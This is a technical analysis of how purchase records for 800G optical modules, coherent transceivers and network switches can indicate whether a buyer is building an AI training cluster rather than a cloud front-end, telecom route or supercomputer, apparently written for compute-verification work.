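Cloud operators can buy 800G modules for a front-end network long before any server has an 800G port, because breakout splits each module into several slower links. With eight-way breakout, 5,000 modules on leaf switches could connect 40,000 servers at 100G each. Such an order should come with many slower modules or cables for the servers, though the buyer may already own them or order them from another supplier.

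Breakout also creates a problem for the server-side test. NVIDIA doesn't sell a 200G module in its current 400G family, so a customer who wants 200G at the server buys a 400G module and a splitter cable that connects it to only half of a switch port's channels. Arista describes the same arrangement for 200G network cards. In the GB300 parts list, 12 switch modules of 800G serve 48 server-side modules of 400G, so each server-side module runs at 200G. As ordinary cloud servers move up to 200G, their operators may buy thousands of 400G modules for non-AI machines.

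Cable types and module counts help show whether 400G server-side modules run at full or half speed. In NVIDIA's catalogue, MFP7E10 and MFP7E30 are straight fiber cables, while MFP7E20 and MFP7E40 are splitters, which suggest half speed. Two 400G server-side modules for each switch-side module suggest full speed, while four suggest half speed. Server-side modules of 800G are better evidence for now. But NVIDIA's next family has no 400G module, so a customer who wants 400G buys an 800G module with a splitter. In a few years, 800G modules at the server end may be as ambiguous as 400G modules are becoming.

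### How the SR8 signature faded

The type of fiber used to be better evidence than it is now. NVIDIA's early 800G clusters used many multimode SR8 modules, and shortages of the lasers inside multimode modules held back shipments across the industry. According to LightCounting's analysis in Lightwave, the multimode market recovered in mid-2024 as NVIDIA moved from SR8 to DR8. If NVIDIA's switch helped end the shortage, the company must have been buying a large share of the supply, so a big SR8 order in 2023 was a fairly good sign of an NVIDIA cluster.

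The likelihood ratio measures how good such a sign is by dividing how often a feature appears in orders for one use by how often it appears in orders for another. Nobody has published these frequencies for 800G modules, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that before the change, SR8 appeared in 60% of back-end orders and 10% of front-end orders. The likelihood ratio was then 6, and an SR8 order would have raised the odds of back-end use from 3 to 1 to 18 to 1. If SR8 now appears in only 20% of back-end orders and still in 10% of front-end orders, the ratio is 2 and the same order raises the odds only to 6 to 1.

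The absence of SR8 is also weaker evidence than it was. Before the change, 40% of back-end orders and 90% of front-end orders would have lacked it, so an order without SR8 would have reduced the odds of a back-end network from 3 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1. Afterward the figures are 80% and 90%, so the odds fall only to about 2.7 to 1. An analyst still working from the 2023 pattern would mistake many AI clusters for ordinary data centers.

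The change isn't complete, since NVIDIA's parts list for the GB300 still contains SR8 modules for both the servers and the switches. But its newer products lean toward single-mode. NVIDIA offers no multimode modules at 200 gigabits per channel because suitable lasers are not yet available, and Nowell and Roberts describe standards work on such modules as just beginning. Current single-mode cables also work with the next generation, which gives a builder another reason to pay for them even on short links.

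For its Rubin NVL8 servers, NVIDIA makes a separate single-mode module, the MMS4X00-NM-HGX. It uses the same general type of optics as an ordinary 500-meter switch module, the MMS4X00-NM, and the part numbers differ only in the -HGX ending. The full part number is therefore strong evidence of an AI server, but a customs description such as "800G single-mode transceiver, 500 m" fits both modules. The shape may not help either, because NVIDIA lists the server module as finned, contrary to the usual rule.

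The number of optical channels in a module is now another clue to where it will be used. Most 800G modules have eight channels of 100 gigabits, but newer ones have four channels of 200 gigabits. Arista explains that only the newer kind can exchange data with 1.6T modules. NVIDIA sells a four-channel 800G module, a flat-top with a reach of 500 meters, for the network cards of its B300 and GB300 servers. Since AI back-ends are moving to 1.6T switches well ahead of front-ends, a large order for four-channel modules in late 2026 is good evidence of a back-end. The names are easy to confuse, because "800G DR4" means the new four-channel type and "2xDR4" means the old eight-channel type. This evidence will also weaken once cloud companies install 1.6T switches in their front-ends.

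### How well each feature separates the buyers

The grades below are judgments, because no measured frequencies exist. "Strong" means the feature is probably at least ten times as common in AI back-end orders as in orders for the rival use, "moderate" means three to ten times, "weak" means less than three times, and "none" means about equally common. The column for long links covers telecom transport and data-center interconnect, but not the short links inside carriers' buildings.

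An analyst shouldn't multiply the ratios for several features as if the features were independent. For example, Cisco's flat-top 800G modules come only in 50-meter and 500-meter types, so an analyst who already knows that a Cisco 800G module is a flat-top learns nothing more from its short reach.

| Feature of the order | Against a cloud front-end | Against long links | Against a conventional supercomputer |
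|---|---|---|---|
| Number of 800G modules alone | Weak | Weak | None |
| Reach of 500 m or less | Weak | Strong | None |
| Multimode (SR8 or VR8) | Weak; moderate before mid-2024 | Strong | None |
| OSFP instead of QSFP-DD | Weak | None | None |
| Many server-side 400G modules | Moderate, or weak if they come with splitter cables | Strong | None |
| Many server-side 800G modules | Strong | Strong | Weak |
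| Many four-channel 800G modules | Strong in 2026, but fading | Strong | Weak |

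## Ruling out telecom transport and links between data centers

Long-distance telecom is the easiest ordinary use to rule out. A carrier's route between two cities takes only a few dozen 800G modules. They are an expensive type, and the route also uses equipment that an AI back-end inside one building does not need.

### What a carrier buys for a route

New fiber between cities is expensive, so carriers send many signals down each fiber. Each coherent module on a route transmits on its own wavelength, a slightly different color of infrared light. A multiplexer combines the wavelengths onto one fiber, and a matching device separates them at the far end. The light weakens as it travels, so the carrier installs amplifiers in small huts along the route, usually about 80 km apart. An amplifier boosts all the wavelengths on a fiber at once, so the carrier only needs to buy more modules to add traffic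 later.

At each end, a router passes the traffic on to the rest of the network. In the traditional design that Nowell and Roberts describe, the router uses a short-reach module to send the signal to a transponder, a separate device that puts it on a coherent wavelength. In the newer design, a coherent module plugs straight into the router, so the carrier needs neither the transponder nor the short-reach modules. Dell'Oro Group (2026) expects most ZR and ZR+ modules, the standard plug-in coherent types, to go into routers and switches, and forecasts that shipments will grow 29% a year for five years.

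A 1,000 km telecom route with 20 wavelengths at 800G carries 16 terabits per second in each direction. If the carrier puts coherent modules in its routers, it needs one at each end of each wavelength, or 40 in all. It also needs two routers, a multiplexer at each end and about 12 amplifier sites. In Cisco's GB300 design, a single rack of 72 accelerators needs 288 back-end modules, including its share of those in the leaf and spine switches, which is about seven times as many as the telecom route.

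The count of 40 is right only if the signal can cover the whole distance at full speed. Cisco's longest-reaching 800G modules can do this, but Juniper gives a nominal reach of 450 km at 800 gigabits per second, 900 km at 600 and 1,800 km at 400. A carrier using Juniper's modules could receive and retransmit every signal at two points along the way, which would divide the route into three stretches and take 120 modules. Or it could run 40 wavelengths at 400 gigabits per second, which would take 80. Either way, the carrier would need less than half as many modules as one GB300 rack uses.

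Many routes are shorter. KT, a South Korean carrier, tested wavelengths of 1.2 terabits per second over the 530 km between Seoul and Busan, and 1.6 terabits per second over the 110 km between Seoul and Cheonan, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Successfully Applies 1.6 Terabit Speed Transmission Network Pilot*.

Carriers that still use transponders also buy four short-reach modules per wavelength, one for the router and one for the transponder at each end. The example route would need 80. An order of 5,000 would serve 1,250 wavelengths, enough for 62 such routes, and the carrier would also need 2,500 transponder ports. Carriers have other short links inside their buildings, so this isn't a strict limit. But if a carrier has ordered 5,000 short-reach modules and hardly any long-distance equipment, the analyst should ask what else it is building.

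A whole national network is a different matter. Huawei's *全系列400G/800G解决方案*, a Chinese-language product brochure, describes a network that covers 31 of China's provinces and regions with over 190,000 km of links, where each system can carry 80 wavelengths of 400 gigabits. If the carrier filled every wavelength and had equipment at both ends of each 1,000 km stretch, it would need

190 × 80 × 2 = 30,400

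coherent modules or transponder ports. That is more than the 18,432 modules in the 64-rack version of Cisco's AI cluster, so a country's total imports of optics can't rule out telecom. Individual deliveries are more useful, because the carrier would spread its modules over hundreds of sites and probably several years.

### 800ZR, 800ZR+ and ordinary data-center interconnect

The industry designed 800ZR for links between data centers. OIF, a forum of carriers and equipment makers, published the standard as *Implementation Agreement for 800ZR Coherent Interfaces* (2024). It is intended for single spans of fiber 80 to 120 km long, with amplifiers at the ends and no amplifier huts along the way. Cisco's version also works without amplifiers up to 75 km. The standard allows 32 wavelengths on each fiber pair, for a total of 25.6 terabits per second in each direction.

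800ZR+, which Cisco writes as 800G ZR+, reaches farther than 800ZR because it uses lower-power signal levels more often than higher ones, so the receiver can tolerate more noise. It therefore suits carriers' regional routes as well as links between data centers hundreds of kilometers apart. Both 800ZR and 800ZR+ modules draw nearly twice the power of a 500-meter module. Because the router must be able to cool them, an analyst can check whether the router model in an order supports them.

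The part numbers are easy to misread. Cisco's DP08SFP8-ZRA-A2 is an 800ZR module, and DP08SFP8-ZRB-A2 is an 800ZR+ module. DP08SFP8-LRB-A2 is also an 800ZR+ module. Its L stands for the L-band, a second range of wavelengths that operators use to double a fiber's capacity. "LR" is usually the code for a 10 km reach, but this module reaches 100 times as far.

Cloud companies usually have several data centers in a region, so that a fire or power failure at one doesn't stop the service. Suppose a company has three data centers, each about 60 km from the other two, and fills one fiber pair between every two sites with 800ZR. It needs 64 modules per fiber pair, or 192 in all, which is fewer than one GB300 rack needs. Sales of equipment for such links rose 45% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Lightwave's *Data center interconnect (DCI) IPoDWDM and WDM system use grew 45%*,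 so growth in coherent orders is normal even in a country that builds no AI clusters.

Until recently, an analyst could have ruled out AI training as the reason for an order made up mainly of coherent modules, multiplexers and amplifiers.

### Training clusters with long links

Scale-across networks weaken that conclusion because they also use long-reach coherent modules. Nowell and Roberts explain that operators build these networks because power limits how far one site can grow (Meta's planned Hyperion data center may draw up to 5 gigawatts). In Fierce Network's *Optical transmission vendors predict high demand for 400G, 800G in 2026*, Rob Shore of Nokia cites a projection of more than one million high-speed modules a year for these networks by 2030. Nokia sells this equipment, so the projection deserves some caution, but Meta has already begun a large deployment with 800ZR+.

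Module type alone is not enough to identify how a link is used. Cisco sells the same 800ZR and 800ZR+ products for ordinary data-center links, carrier networks and AI scale-across. The chip company Marvell has a 1.6T coherent module for data centers up to 1,000 km apart, according to Electronic Design's *1.6T Optical Transceiver Links Long-Distance Data Centers* (2026). Higher speed isn't a sure sign of AI either. Fierce Network reports that the carriers Lumen, e& and Cirion have all adopted 1.6T wavelengths from the equipment maker Ciena for both cloud and AI traffic.

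The amount of capacity is more informative, though a training link can be small. Suppose an operator trains a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 in two buildings, each holding complete copies of the model. Each building first adds up the gradients from its own accelerators, so only one full set, 1.342 × 10¹² bytes, has to cross in each direction at every step. To do that in one second, the link must carry

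1.342 × 10¹² × 8 ≈ 10.7 × 10¹² bits per second,

or 10.7 terabits per second. That takes 14 wavelengths of 800G and 28 modules, fewer than the telecom route. Distance adds little delay, because light crosses 1,000 km of fiber in about 5 milliseconds and a training step may take 10 seconds.

An operator who splits a single copy of the model between the buildings would need much more capacity, because the two parts exchange data many times within each step. At most, the link would need to carry traffic from every accelerator in one building sending to the other at full speed. If each building has 1,152 accelerators, and each accelerator sends 800 gigabits per second, the link would need 1,152 wavelengths. The table compares these cases, assuming up to 32 wavelengths on each fiber pair.

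| Link | Wavelengths at 800G | Coherent modules | Fiber pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom route of 1,000 km | 20 | 40 | 1 |
| Ordinary link between two data centers, one full fiber pair | 32 | 64 | 1 |
| Training in two buildings, gradients only | 14 | 28 | 1 |
| Two buildings of 1,152 accelerators, link at a tenth of full speed | 116 | 232 | 4 |
| The same buildings, link at full speed | 1,152 | 2,304 | 36 |

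### What marks off a scale-across purchase

Hundreds of wavelengths between one pair of sites are good evidence of a scale-across network. An ordinary cloud company could need that much capacity between two very large sites, so the analyst should compare the capacity with the size of the data centers. Ordinary cloud traffic is a more plausible explanation for a link of 100 terabits per second between two sites with hundreds of thousands of servers than between two small buildings. Low capacity is much less informative, as the 14-wavelength example shows.

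Fiber count is a related clue. Nowell and Roberts say that planners ask how many wavelengths they need in traditional transport, but how many fibers they need in scale-across. In their example, a router has 32 ports of 1.6T, with 16 facing the building and 16 facing the long-distance link. The 16 long-distance wavelengths fill the usual band of a fiber pair, so each router needs its own pair. An order with equal numbers of short-reach and coherent modules, and with many identical routers for two addresses, would fit this design. A carrier's order would more likely have a few routers for each of many addresses.

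Operators often lease fiber, so the analyst may not see it. But each fiber pair needs its own multiplexers and amplifiers, so the analyst can count these to estimate the number of pairs. The full-speed link in the table would need 72 multiplexers, two for each of 36 pairs. Cloud companies increasingly buy this equipment separately from the modules. Sales of these separate systems rose by nearly 90% in a year, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Optical Transport Market +24% in Q3 2026 due to Hyperscaler Cloud Demand*. One supplier's records may therefore show only the modules or only the other equipment, and the analyst may need customs data or a second supplier's records to find the rest.

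The equipment at the two ends also helps show whether a link joins AI back-end networks. The evidence is stronger if both sites receive the same generation of accelerators and back-end switches, and if the routers between them have deep buffers (memory that holds data when a long link is congested). Matching coherent modules don't help, because every link needs compatible modules at both ends. An ordinary link would connect storage systems and front-end networks. AI sites have those too, so the analyst would need to know which switches the routers connect to, and purchase records seldom show that.

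Dell'Oro Group reports that neoclouds have started deciding to buy more optical transport equipment. A large coherent order is more suspicious from a neocloud than from an older cloud company, because a neocloud has less ordinary user data to copy between sites. But the neocloud may only want to move training data or connect its customers.

A government hiding a cluster has an extra reason to split it among several buildings, because satellite detection weakens sharply for sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Four buildings with 1,152 GB300 accelerators each would hold about 10,400 H100-equivalents together, but only about 2,600 per building. Three links of 14 wavelengths each could connect one building to the other three with only 84 coherent modules. If an analyst dismissed those modules as telecom equipment, the verifier would lose evidence that the four sites belong together. The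 buildings would still need 18,432 short-reach modules in total, but these might appear in the records as four unrelated orders.

### Coherent modules for campuses

The word "coherent" in a customs record no longer implies a long link. OIF's 800LR standard covers unamplified coherent links of up to 10 km and is meant for data-center interconnect, business campuses and the edges of city networks. Nowell and Roberts explain that coherent optics become competitive at shorter distances as speeds rise, and the next generation of Ethernet standards will use them for links of 10 to 40 km.

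An 800LR module transmits on one fixed wavelength, so each link needs its own fiber pair. An operator that wants 500 links between two buildings a few kilometers apart would need 1,000 800LR modules and 500 fiber pairs, but no multiplexers. With 800ZR, it would need the same number of modules but only 16 fiber pairs, plus 32 multiplexers. A large order of 800LR without multiplexers or amplifiers therefore suggests a campus, and an analyst can rule out a long-distance route. The analyst would need to know what is in the buildings to tell whether the campus trains AI, but 500 links carry 400 terabits per second, which is far more than the telecom route and enough to make an AI cluster a plausible explanation.

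### Carriers that build AI clusters

Carriers also build AI data centers and rent network capacity to companies that do, so the buyer's name settles little.

In October 2026, KT began selling lines of 400 and 800 gigabits per second for AI data centers. Its previous maximum was about 100 gigabits per second, according to the Korean-language report *최대 800Gbps 대역폭 지원⋯KT, AI 전용회선 출시* (안, 2026). KT is targeting operators of these data centers and companies building large AI systems. IEEE ComSoc's *KT’s 800 Gbps “AI-Dedicated Lines” for AI Data-Center Interconnects* lists the uses as moving training data, saving checkpoints, running inference at several sites and synchronizing groups of GPUs. KT plans the routes over its national network of 840,000 km of fiber cable, with a second path in case the first fails.

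One of these lines would be slow for conventional training of a model like DeepSeek-R1, because sending the gradients would take longer than the training step. It would be more than enough for distributed training methods such as DiLoCo, which need far less bandwidth. A customer could also rent 14 lines to match the capacity of the gradient link in the table.

KT's supplier would record KT as the buyer of the modules, whoever the customer was. Each line needs two coherent modules, or four if the backup path has its own wavelength (KT hasn't published how the backup works), so 100 lines would need 200 to 400. Elsewhere, cloud companies also obtain dark fiber (fiber without equipment) and ready-made wavelengths from carriers when they expand into new markets, according to Lightwave's *DCI pushes optical demand to grow 16% in 2026*. A cloud company that uses dark fiber buys the modules itself,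 but if it uses a ready-made wavelength, the carrier buys them and only the carrier's customer contracts show who uses the link.

KT is also building its own AI sites. *KT Targets 1 GW of AI Data Centers* (Converge Digest, 2026) reports that the company aims for 1 gigawatt of AI data centers, in an 18 trillion won ($11.8 billion) investment program that also includes submarine cables. KT could therefore place orders for a back-end network and an undersea route in the same month.

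Public tenders show China's carriers seeking equipment for AI clusters. In July 2026, China Mobile invited bids for about 3,840 accelerators in 480 compute nodes, partly to expand its AI computing center in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, according to C114's *中国移动人工智能超节点设备集采，规模为3840卡* (2026). In September it sought another 20,480 accelerators, 82 storage systems and 448 RoCE switches, a type of Ethernet switch that AI clusters use to transfer data directly between machines' memories. 智东西's *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026) puts the value of the September tender at 11.6 to 11.7 billion yuan. Caixin's *中国移动、中国电信相继启动大规模超节点集采 运营商加码智算投资* (2026) reports that the next batch, in November, was for 52,160 accelerators.

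Even at one optical module per accelerator, the September purchase would need 20,480 modules, the same number as 512 of the 1,000 km routes. An analyst who assumed that a telephone company's optics were for its telephone network would be badly wrong. Such purchases are not new. China Securities Journal (2024) reported that China Unicom was buying 2,503 AI servers with 688 RoCE switches, while China Telecom had planned to buy 4,175 AI servers with 1,182 switches for InfiniBand. Both come to roughly one switch for every 3.5 servers, a ratio that no long-distance route needs.

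Prices can help distinguish a carrier's AI servers from its other servers when the descriptions are vague. In June 2026, China Telecom sought 40,000 "high-performance servers" for about 11.5 billion yuan, or roughly 290,000 yuan each, according to 智东西. In November, it sought 5,248 AI servers and supporting equipment for at most 25.788 billion yuan, or up to 4.9 million yuan per server, Caixin reports. The June servers were priced at about a seventeenth of that maximum, so they probably contained few accelerators, if any.

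A secret cluster wouldn't appear in a public tender, and a carrier would be a good place to hide one because it already buys accelerators, short-reach optics and long-distance equipment in large quantities and has thousands of buildings with power and fiber. A verifier would need the carrier's purchases broken down by delivery address. If 5,000 short-reach modules went to one building where the carrier had declared no AI cluster, inspectors would know which building to visit.

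## What a switch order shows: radix, buffers and protocol

A buyer of 5,000 modules also needs switches for most of them, and those switches may appear in the same supplier or customs records. The GB300 design from Cisco (2026) uses 82 back-end switches for 1,152 accelerators. An analyst can use the switches' model numbers to find their port count, buffer size and network protocol. Port count is the easiest to look up, but it does little to distinguish an AI back-end from a cloud front-end.

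### From chip capacity to ports

The total capacity of a switch's main chip limits how many ports it can run. A chip that handles 51.2 terabits per second can run

51.2 ÷ 0.8 = 64

ports at 800G, or 128 at 400G. A 102.4-terabit chip doubles both, to 128 ports at 800G or 256 at 400G. The number of ports at a given speed is the switch's radix.

The buyer can change a switch's radix, or number of ports, after delivery. IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* (2026) compares two 102.4-terabit chips, Cisco's G300 and Broadcom's Tomahawk 6. Both have 512 electrical lanes of 200 gigabits. Either chip has 64 ports of 1.6T with eight lanes per port, or 512 ports of 200G with one lane per port.

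| Product | Type | Capacity | Ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco N9364E-SG2-O | Ethernet switch | 51.2 Tb/s | 64 × 800G or 128 × 400G |
| Cisco N9164E-NS4-O | Ethernet switch with an NVIDIA chip | 51.2 Tb/s | 64 × 800G or 128 × 400G |
| NVIDIA SN5610, SN5600D | Ethernet switch | 51.2 Tb/s | 64 × 800G or up to 256 × 200G |
| Cisco G300, Broadcom Tomahawk 6 | Ethernet chips for newer switches | 102.4 Tb/s | 64 × 1.6T, 128 × 800G or 512 × 200G |
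| NVIDIA Q3400-RA | InfiniBand switch | 115.2 Tb/s | 144 × 800G |
| NVIDIA Q3200-RA | Two InfiniBand switches in one box | 57.6 Tb/s | 2 × 36 × 800G |
| Cisco 8223-64E, 8223-64EF | Deep-buffer router | 51.2 Tb/s | 64 × 800G |

Counting sockets can give the wrong radix. According to NVIDIA, the Q3400-RA has 72 sockets, each serving two 800G ports, so its radix is 144. An analyst who used 72 would underestimate the size of the largest two-layer network these switches could form by a factor of four.

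### Why large clusters want high radix

Suppose every switch has *k* ports and the network has no oversubscription. Each leaf uses half of its ports for accelerators and half for spines. Each spine needs one port for every leaf, so the network can have at most *k* leaves. Two tiers (layers of switches) can therefore join

k × k/2 = k²/2

endpoints, which are the servers' connections to the network, usually one per accelerator. A full network has *k* leaves and *k*/2 spines.

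To go further, the designer adds a third tier. The leaves and spines now form groups, each with *k*/2 leaves and *k*/2 spines. Every spine uses half of its ports for the leaves in its group and half for the new top tier. A group has k/2 × k/2 = k²/4 endpoints. Each top switch has one port for each group, so there can be *k* groups and

k × k²/4 = k³/4

endpoints.

| Radix | Endpoints in two tiers | Switches | Endpoints in three tiers | Switches |
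|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,048 | 96 | 65,536 | 5,120 |
| 128 | 8,192 | 192 | 524,288 | 20,480 |
| 144 | 10,368 | 216 | 746,496 | 25,920 |

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives the same endpoint and switch counts for a radix of 64. Doubling the radix lets a two-tier network connect four times as many endpoints, so the builder can put off adding a third tier.

A third tier is expensive because it adds another link, with a switch port at each end, for every endpoint. This raises the number of switch ports per endpoint from three to five, an increase of 67%. All About Circuits gives the same percentage for the extra optics, along with roughly twice the power consumption. Including the module in the server, the total rises from four modules per accelerator to six, or 50%. Cisco's two-tier network for 4,608 accelerators uses 18,432 modules, while its three-tier network for 9,216 uses 55,296.

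Estimating a cluster's size from a module order depends on the number of network tiers. Cisco advises customers who plan to grow beyond 4,608 accelerators to build three tiers from the start. An order of 6,912 modules could therefore serve 1,728 accelerators in a finished two-tier network, or 1,152 in the first block of a much larger three-tier network.

Builders can also raise the radix by splitting each accelerator's connection among several separate networks, called planes. If an 800G connection is split into two 400G connections, a 51.2-terabit switch offers 128 ports instead of 64, and each plane can join 8,192 endpoints in two tiers. Cisco's two-plane design connects only 4,608 accelerators because each leaf uses 72 of its 128 ports, so an analyst who applied the formula to the number of switches would overestimate the cluster's size.

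The savings grow with network size. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024) calculates that connecting 800,000 GPUs with 64-port switches would take four tiers and 87,500 switches, and that splitting each connection into four planes would cut the switch count by about a third. For 65,536 accelerators with 1.6T each, *Multi-Plane HyperX* (Wang, Lei and Dong, 2026) estimates a network cost of about $10,300 per accelerator with three tiers and $5,100 with eight two-tier planes. Part of the difference comes from the assumed module prices, $1,200 for 1.6T and $100 for 200G. If the 200G module cost $150, the same price per gigabit as the 1.6T module, the saving would be about a third instead of half.

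### Radix as evidence

High radix is most useful for very large clusters, and a secret cluster may be much smaller. A two-tier network can connect *N* endpoints if its switches have a radix of at least √(2N), so 1,152 accelerators need only 48-port switches. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a network of 64-port, 400G InfiniBand switches. With eight planes, the design could have connected 16,384 GPUs in two tiers, but policy and regulatory constraints limited the company to just over 2,000. An order for switches with modest radix is therefore not evidence against an AI cluster.

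High radix isn't a reliable sign of an AI back-end network, because cloud companies also want fewer network tiers. Cisco uses the N9364E-SG2-O in both the back-end and the front-end of its GB300 design. One version of the parts list for 1,152 accelerators has 94 of these switches across both networks, 12 of them in the front-end. NVIDIA uses its 64-port SN5610 and SN5600D for storage and management networks. The chips inside such switches aren't specific to AI. Peter Del Vecchio, who manages Broadcom's Tomahawk line, told Gazettabyte that the company expected its 51.2-terabit Tomahawk 5 to go mainly into general data-center networks. AI demand surged after the chip was already shipping.

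An order for 102.4-terabit switches is better evidence of an AI network for now, because AI builders are the first to buy them in volume. The million 1.6T ports that DIGITIMES reports for the third quarter of 2026 would fill about 16,000 such switches at 64 ports each. But any fixed capacity threshold soon becomes outdated. A Broadcom (2026) chart shows switch capacity rising from 640 gigabits per second at the start of the 2010s to 102.4 terabits per second, a factor of 160.

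Radix used to be a good way to tell data-center switches from carrier routers, but both of Cisco's 8223 routers now have 64 ports of 800G, one model with OSFP sockets and the other with QSFP (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Cisco's largest router chassis in the same family has 18 slots for cards of 28.8 terabits each, enough for 648 ports of 800G. Software also makes switches and routers harder to tell apart. Large cloud companies can turn switches into routers with their own software, and DriveNets sells similar software to carriers (Morgan, 2026, *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking*).

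The number of switches or routers going to one address is still a good way to tell an AI back-end from a carrier network. The 82 switches in Cisco's back-end could run 5,248 ports of 800G. A carrier's route with 20 wavelengths needs only one 64-port router at each end. A large carrier might buy 82 routers, but it would send them to dozens of sites.

### Deep buffers

When traffic arrives for a port faster than the port can send it on, the switch stores the excess in its buffer. Once the buffer is full, the switch drops packets, and the sender must transmit them again. A sender slows down only after a signal about the congestion has traveled back to it, so longer links need larger buffers. By a common rule of thumb, a port should be able to hold as much data as it can send in one round trip. Over 1,000 km of fiber, a round trip takes about 10 milliseconds, so an 800G port would need

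800 × 10⁹ × 0.01 ÷ 8 = 10⁹ bytes,

or 1 gigabyte. Over 500 meters, the same port would need only about 500 kilobytes.

A switch chip can hold a small buffer in its own memory, but gigabytes of buffer per port require extra memory chips. A buyer whose links all stay inside one building has less reason to pay for them. Cisco (2026) markets its deep-buffer routers for data-center interconnect, large network cores, and peering (the exchange of traffic between network operators). Morgan reports that service providers and cloud providers accounted for $2.9 billion of the $3.75 billion spent on routers in the first quarter of 2026.

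But the same routers also suit AI clusters spread over several sites, and Cisco presents the P200, the chip in the 8223, for this use. According to Converge Digest's *Cisco Launches 51.2T Routing System for Distributed AI Workloads* (2025), the first 8223s went to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, and the router supports coherent modules with a reach of 1,000 km. An analyst therefore can't tell from the router alone whether the buyer is a carrier or is linking AI sites. The rest of the delivery is more informative, since one or two deep-buffer routers arriving with 82 ordinary switches would fit an AI site linked to another, while a carrier's site would have routers and few switches.

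Some builders also use deep buffers inside a cluster, where many accelerators may send data to the same port at once. Arista's 7700R4 is a deep-buffer system built for this, and Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks* lists it among products optimized for large AI clusters. An analyst who treated every deep-buffer system as telecom equipment would misclassify the 7700R4.

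### InfiniBand and Ethernet

Cloud front-ends and carrier networks run on Ethernet because they must work with many kinds of other equipment. InfiniBand needs its own switches and network cards, and its main attraction is low delay. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes it as the better choice for delay-sensitive work, though significantly more expensive. A large InfiniBand order is therefore strong evidence against cloud front-end or telecom use.

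An order for InfiniBand switches barely helps to tell whether the buyer is building an AI cluster or a conventional supercomputer, because many supercomputing labs still prefer InfiniBand, according to Morgan. The order could also be for an AI cluster's storage network, since NVIDIA recommends the smaller Q3200 for connecting new clusters to older InfiniBand storage.

A switch order without InfiniBand is weaker evidence against an AI back-end network than it used to be. IEEE ComSoc (2026) puts InfiniBand's share of data-center switches at about 80% in 2023, which is plausible only for AI clusters, because front-ends were then a much larger market and ran on Ethernet. By 2025, Ethernet had more than two thirds of switch sales in AI clusters, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026), which names Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle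 and xAI among the companies adopting Ethernet.

If these sales shares also held for orders, and 1% of front-end orders were for InfiniBand (an invented figure), an InfiniBand order today would raise the odds that the network is a back-end from 3:1 to about 100:1. An Ethernet order would lower them only to 2:1. When InfiniBand had 80% of back-end sales, an Ethernet order would have lowered them to 0.6:1, making a front-end more likely.

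Even an order clearly for InfiniBand switches may not mean a new cluster. Dell'Oro Group believes upgrades of existing clusters accounted for a significant portion of the jump in InfiniBand sales in early 2026. If the switches went to a declared site, inspectors could check whether they replaced older ones.

An analyst who looks only at modules can also miss an InfiniBand cluster. NVIDIA's Q3450-LD switch has optical parts built in next to the switch chip, so fiber connects directly to its 144 ports. A cluster of 1,152 accelerators using this switch would need only the 1,152 modules in its servers, instead of 4,608. The analyst would have to look for the switches by name, and an invoice may not use the familiar name. For example, the Q3400-RA is 920-9B36F-00RX-8S0 in NVIDIA's newer numbering.

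### Switches, cards and software as a package

Ordinary Ethernet switches assign each stream of data to one path, more or less at random. That works well with thousands of small streams, but accelerators send a few very large ones. Suppose 36 accelerators on one leaf each send one stream, and the leaf has 36 links to the spines. The chance that a given link gets no stream is

(35/36)³⁶ ≈ 0.36,

so about 13 links stay idle while others have to carry two or more streams. Adaptive routing avoids this by moving traffic to less busy links packet by packet. The packets may then arrive out of order, so the network card at the other end has to be able to handle them. Wang and colleagues describe the same requirement for cards that spread traffic over several planes.

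Manufacturers therefore sell switches, cards and software that work together. NVIDIA's package, Spectrum-X, combines its Spectrum-4 switches with ConnectX-8 cards. Cisco's N9364E-SG2-O can be used in Spectrum-X if the customer buys a Fine Grain Load Balancing license. That license is good evidence of a back-end, because it is of little use on the same switch in a front-end. Cisco's N9164E-NS4-O needs no separate Spectrum-X license, and the parts list includes this switch only for the back-end, so its model number alone is strong evidence.

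Other software provides similar clues. NVIDIA's design for B300 servers includes Unified Fabric Manager, which controls InfiniBand networks, and Mission Control, which manages whole AI clusters. Unified Fabric Manager adds little once the analyst knows that the switches are InfiniBand. Customs records cover physical goods, so the analyst will usually need the supplier's own books to see software licenses.

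Missing parts of the package mean much less. The ConnectX-8 cards come built into GB300 servers, four per tray, so they may not be listed separately on the order. Large cloud companies can write their own network software. A government hiding a cluster could also do without the package and accept a slower network. NVIDIA claims that Spectrum-X makes AI networks 1.6 times as fast as ordinary Ethernet does, so ordinary Ethernet would deliver about 63% of Spectrum-X's performance. DeepSeek's experience suggests that builders can work around missing features. Its older ConnectX-7 cards couldn't spread traffic over several planes, so it gave each GPU's card its own plane and moved data between GPUs inside the server when necessary. On 2,048 GPUs, training ran almost exactly as fast as on a conventional single-plane network.

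The grades in the table are judgments on the same scale as the transceiver grades. Where a feature is more common in the rival use, the table lists that use.

| Feature of the order | Against a cloud front-end | Against telecom and other long links | Against a conventional supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-port 800G switches, quantity unknown | Weak | Moderate for switches, none for routers | None |
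| Dozens of 64-port switches for one address | Weak | Strong | None |
| 102.4-terabit switches | Moderate in 2026, but fading | Strong | Weak |
| Deep-buffer routers | None | Points to long links, including scale-across | None |
| InfiniBand switches | Strong | Strong | None |
| Ethernet switches only | Points weakly to a front-end | Points weakly to long links | Weak |
| Adaptive-routing license or a back-end-only switch model | Strong | Strong | Weak |

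## Telling back-end from cloud front-end networks by the ratios between parts

Cloud companies and AI companies can buy the same modules and switches, but in different proportions, because a back-end network needs much more capacity between its switches per server than a front-end network does.

### Comparing uplinks with downlinks

Suppose the leaf switches in a network have a total capacity of D to the servers and U to the spine. Without oversubscription, U/D is 1. With 3:1 oversubscription, it is 1/3.

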